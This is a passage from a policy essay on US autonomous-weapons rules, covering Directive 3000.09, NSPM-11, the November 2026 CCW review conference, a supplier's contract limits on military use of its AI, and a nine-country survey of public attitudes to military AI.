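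This preference for speed would probably continue under a different secretary. A department can't count the wrongful attacks that testing prevented the way it can count the drones it has delivered. An officer who fields a system quickly gets credit immediately and may have moved to another post by the time a fault appears.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Its central clause requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive also requires that the weapons have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and that the people who authorise or operate them take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

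Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that neither version specifies what level of judgement is "appropriate" or who decides. It also objected that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". The central clause is about how engineers design a weapon, so a drone with a working approval button might satisfy it even if the operator has six seconds to use the button.

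The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that is not a weapon. Software that recommends targets, such as Maven, probably falls into the last group. DiNapoli regards AI in target development as a regulatory gap, and Minab is a strong reason to agree with him. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would bring much decision-support software under the rules.

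On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision, asking how the Pentagon would protect its troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026).

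The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a modest revision. The 90-day period ended on 3 September. In early December, the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public one. The Pentagon could have issued a revision in secret. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) claims that a classified annex deals with autonomous weapons.

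Congress may supply some of the missing detail. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

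NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill still doesn't explain what human judgement would look like. The committee's list is an improvement, especially for investigators, but the objection is fair. The list specifies the controls a machine must have, but not how much time the operator gets or what she must know before using them. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

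Vague rules suit the department that wrote them, because it also applies them and judges its own compliance. They leave commanders room to adapt before an attack, and afterwards the department can call almost any amount of oversight appropriate. They suit junior officers less, because a superior looking for someone to blame can later decide that a junior officer's judgement was not appropriate.

### A fixed standard of human control

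The United States takes the same position abroad. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, sets out three arguments that US diplomats repeat in UN talks. They argue that existing law already demands human judgement in distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing proportionality and taking precautions. They also say a fixed standard would hold back US forces against enemies who ignore it. Their third argument is that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life even without such a standard, because commanders set the mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon before use.

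US diplomats also argue, correctly, that no single threshold suits every weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input than a loitering munition that circles over a crowded city in search of a target. But more than 70 states at the March 2026 talks supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and the second phrase already allows the standard to vary.

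The disagreement is more about the word "control". In March the US delegation rejected the word and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Control depends on what a person can do to the weapon, whereas good faith and care describe the person's attitude. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds reviewing a name from Lavender may have acted in good faith without exercising much control.

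States that want a treaty argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist. Article 57 partly supports their argument, because it requires unlawful attacks to be called off but doesn't require anyone to keep watching or be able to recall the weapon. Mako and Al-Thani, who see real advantages in the US approach, accept that flexible judgement can become a formality when targets arrive in large numbers. They suggest minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. A treaty with tiered controls could set one rule for targeting missiles over open sea and another for targeting people in a city, which would answer much of the US objection.

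### The November 2026 review conference

The two sides met in Geneva in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia did so on the first day by rejecting the agenda.

A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened.

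| When | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

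Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate is said to have insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia says existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

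An expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 before states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The Swiss description is generous, because even if the experts produce a useful draft, Russia or the United States can still veto its content, its legal form, or both. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about binding rules must pursue them elsewhere. A majority could do that, and no single country could stop it. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the countries whose weapons most worry its supporters probably would not join.

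The UN General Assembly can't easily resolve this either. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI there in 2024, then joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing a similar one, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The United States argued that the second resolution could lead towards global governance of the technology.

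### A supplier tries to set limits

Neither domestic rules nor a treaty defined human control, and the AI company Anthropic tried to keep a limit in its contract. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February 2026 and took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

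The Pentagon has a reasonable point about authority. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a commander needs to know that her software will work when she needs it. However, "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and the United States maintains that the law requires no fixed level of human control. Directive 3000.09 adds little certainty because it is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. According to the Lieber Institute article, OpenAI's later agreement referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The protection this gives may depend on whether the Pentagon changes the directive.

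Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The decision alone is not enough evidence for that conclusion, since a government can reject a supplier's veto and still have strict rules of its own. The case for the Pentagon would be stronger if it had published such rules.

NSPM-11 then reduced suppliers' power further. It bars them from disabling or degrading a system without federal approval and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but for obligations on censorship, ideological bias and surveillance, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. These obligations are different from the duty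 to answer for an attack.

The government still depends on Anthropic to some extent. Modern Diplomacy reports that the memorandum includes a waiver for the company's model Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using. A supplier with a product nobody else can match has some bargaining power but loses it when a rival catches up, so a limit that protects civilians shouldn't depend on which company has the best model.

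### What the public will accept

Voters could push governments towards stricter rules. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

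| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country. Otherwise, people made little distinction between the uses. Those who thought AI was good for society were the most supportive, followed by those with hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous lethal system.

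In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw greater risks in AI were unexpectedly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some of them may see it as a strategic necessity, the same reasoning as in the prisoner's dilemma. The survey cannot confirm this because it measured attitudes only once.

The results also suggest that governments will face more opposition to autonomous weapons than to targeting software. If so, a government can reassure most voters by promising that a person will approve each attack, even if that person has only seconds to decide. Opinion may have shifted since the survey, which took place a month before the Minab strike. The air strike scenario did not mention mistakes or the time available for review, and people might have judged it more harshly if it had. The survey did not cover Russia, Israel or Ukraine.

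### Pressures that policy could change

Some of these pressures come from decisions that a government could reverse within a year or two, without Russia's consent. It could restore the testing budget, extend the directive to software that recommends targets, and set a minimum review for attacks near civilians. It could also let someone outside the chain of command judge whether oversight was adequate, even where secrecy keeps the records from the public.

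Competition and jamming are harder to change. A state can't make its rivals cautious, but it can offer to exchange incident reports with them. It can also pay for extra drones or better communication links where live approval matters most.

Even a force with generous budgets, clear rules and no rival would face a trade-off between saving labour and having a person review every target. Suppose a headquarters has 600 targets to check and each takes ten minutes, or 100 hours in all. If software does the checking and a person reviews one target in ten, the human work falls to ten hours, but nobody has considered the other 540. Better software can reduce the number of mistakes among them, but they remain unreviewed. More analysts could review them, but that would require the labour that the force bought the software to save.

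Commanders have always given up knowing some of the details when they delegate. If a general delegates an attack to a colonel, an inquiry can ask the colonel why he chose a particular building. If software chose the building, the inquiry can only ask the general why she trusted the software.
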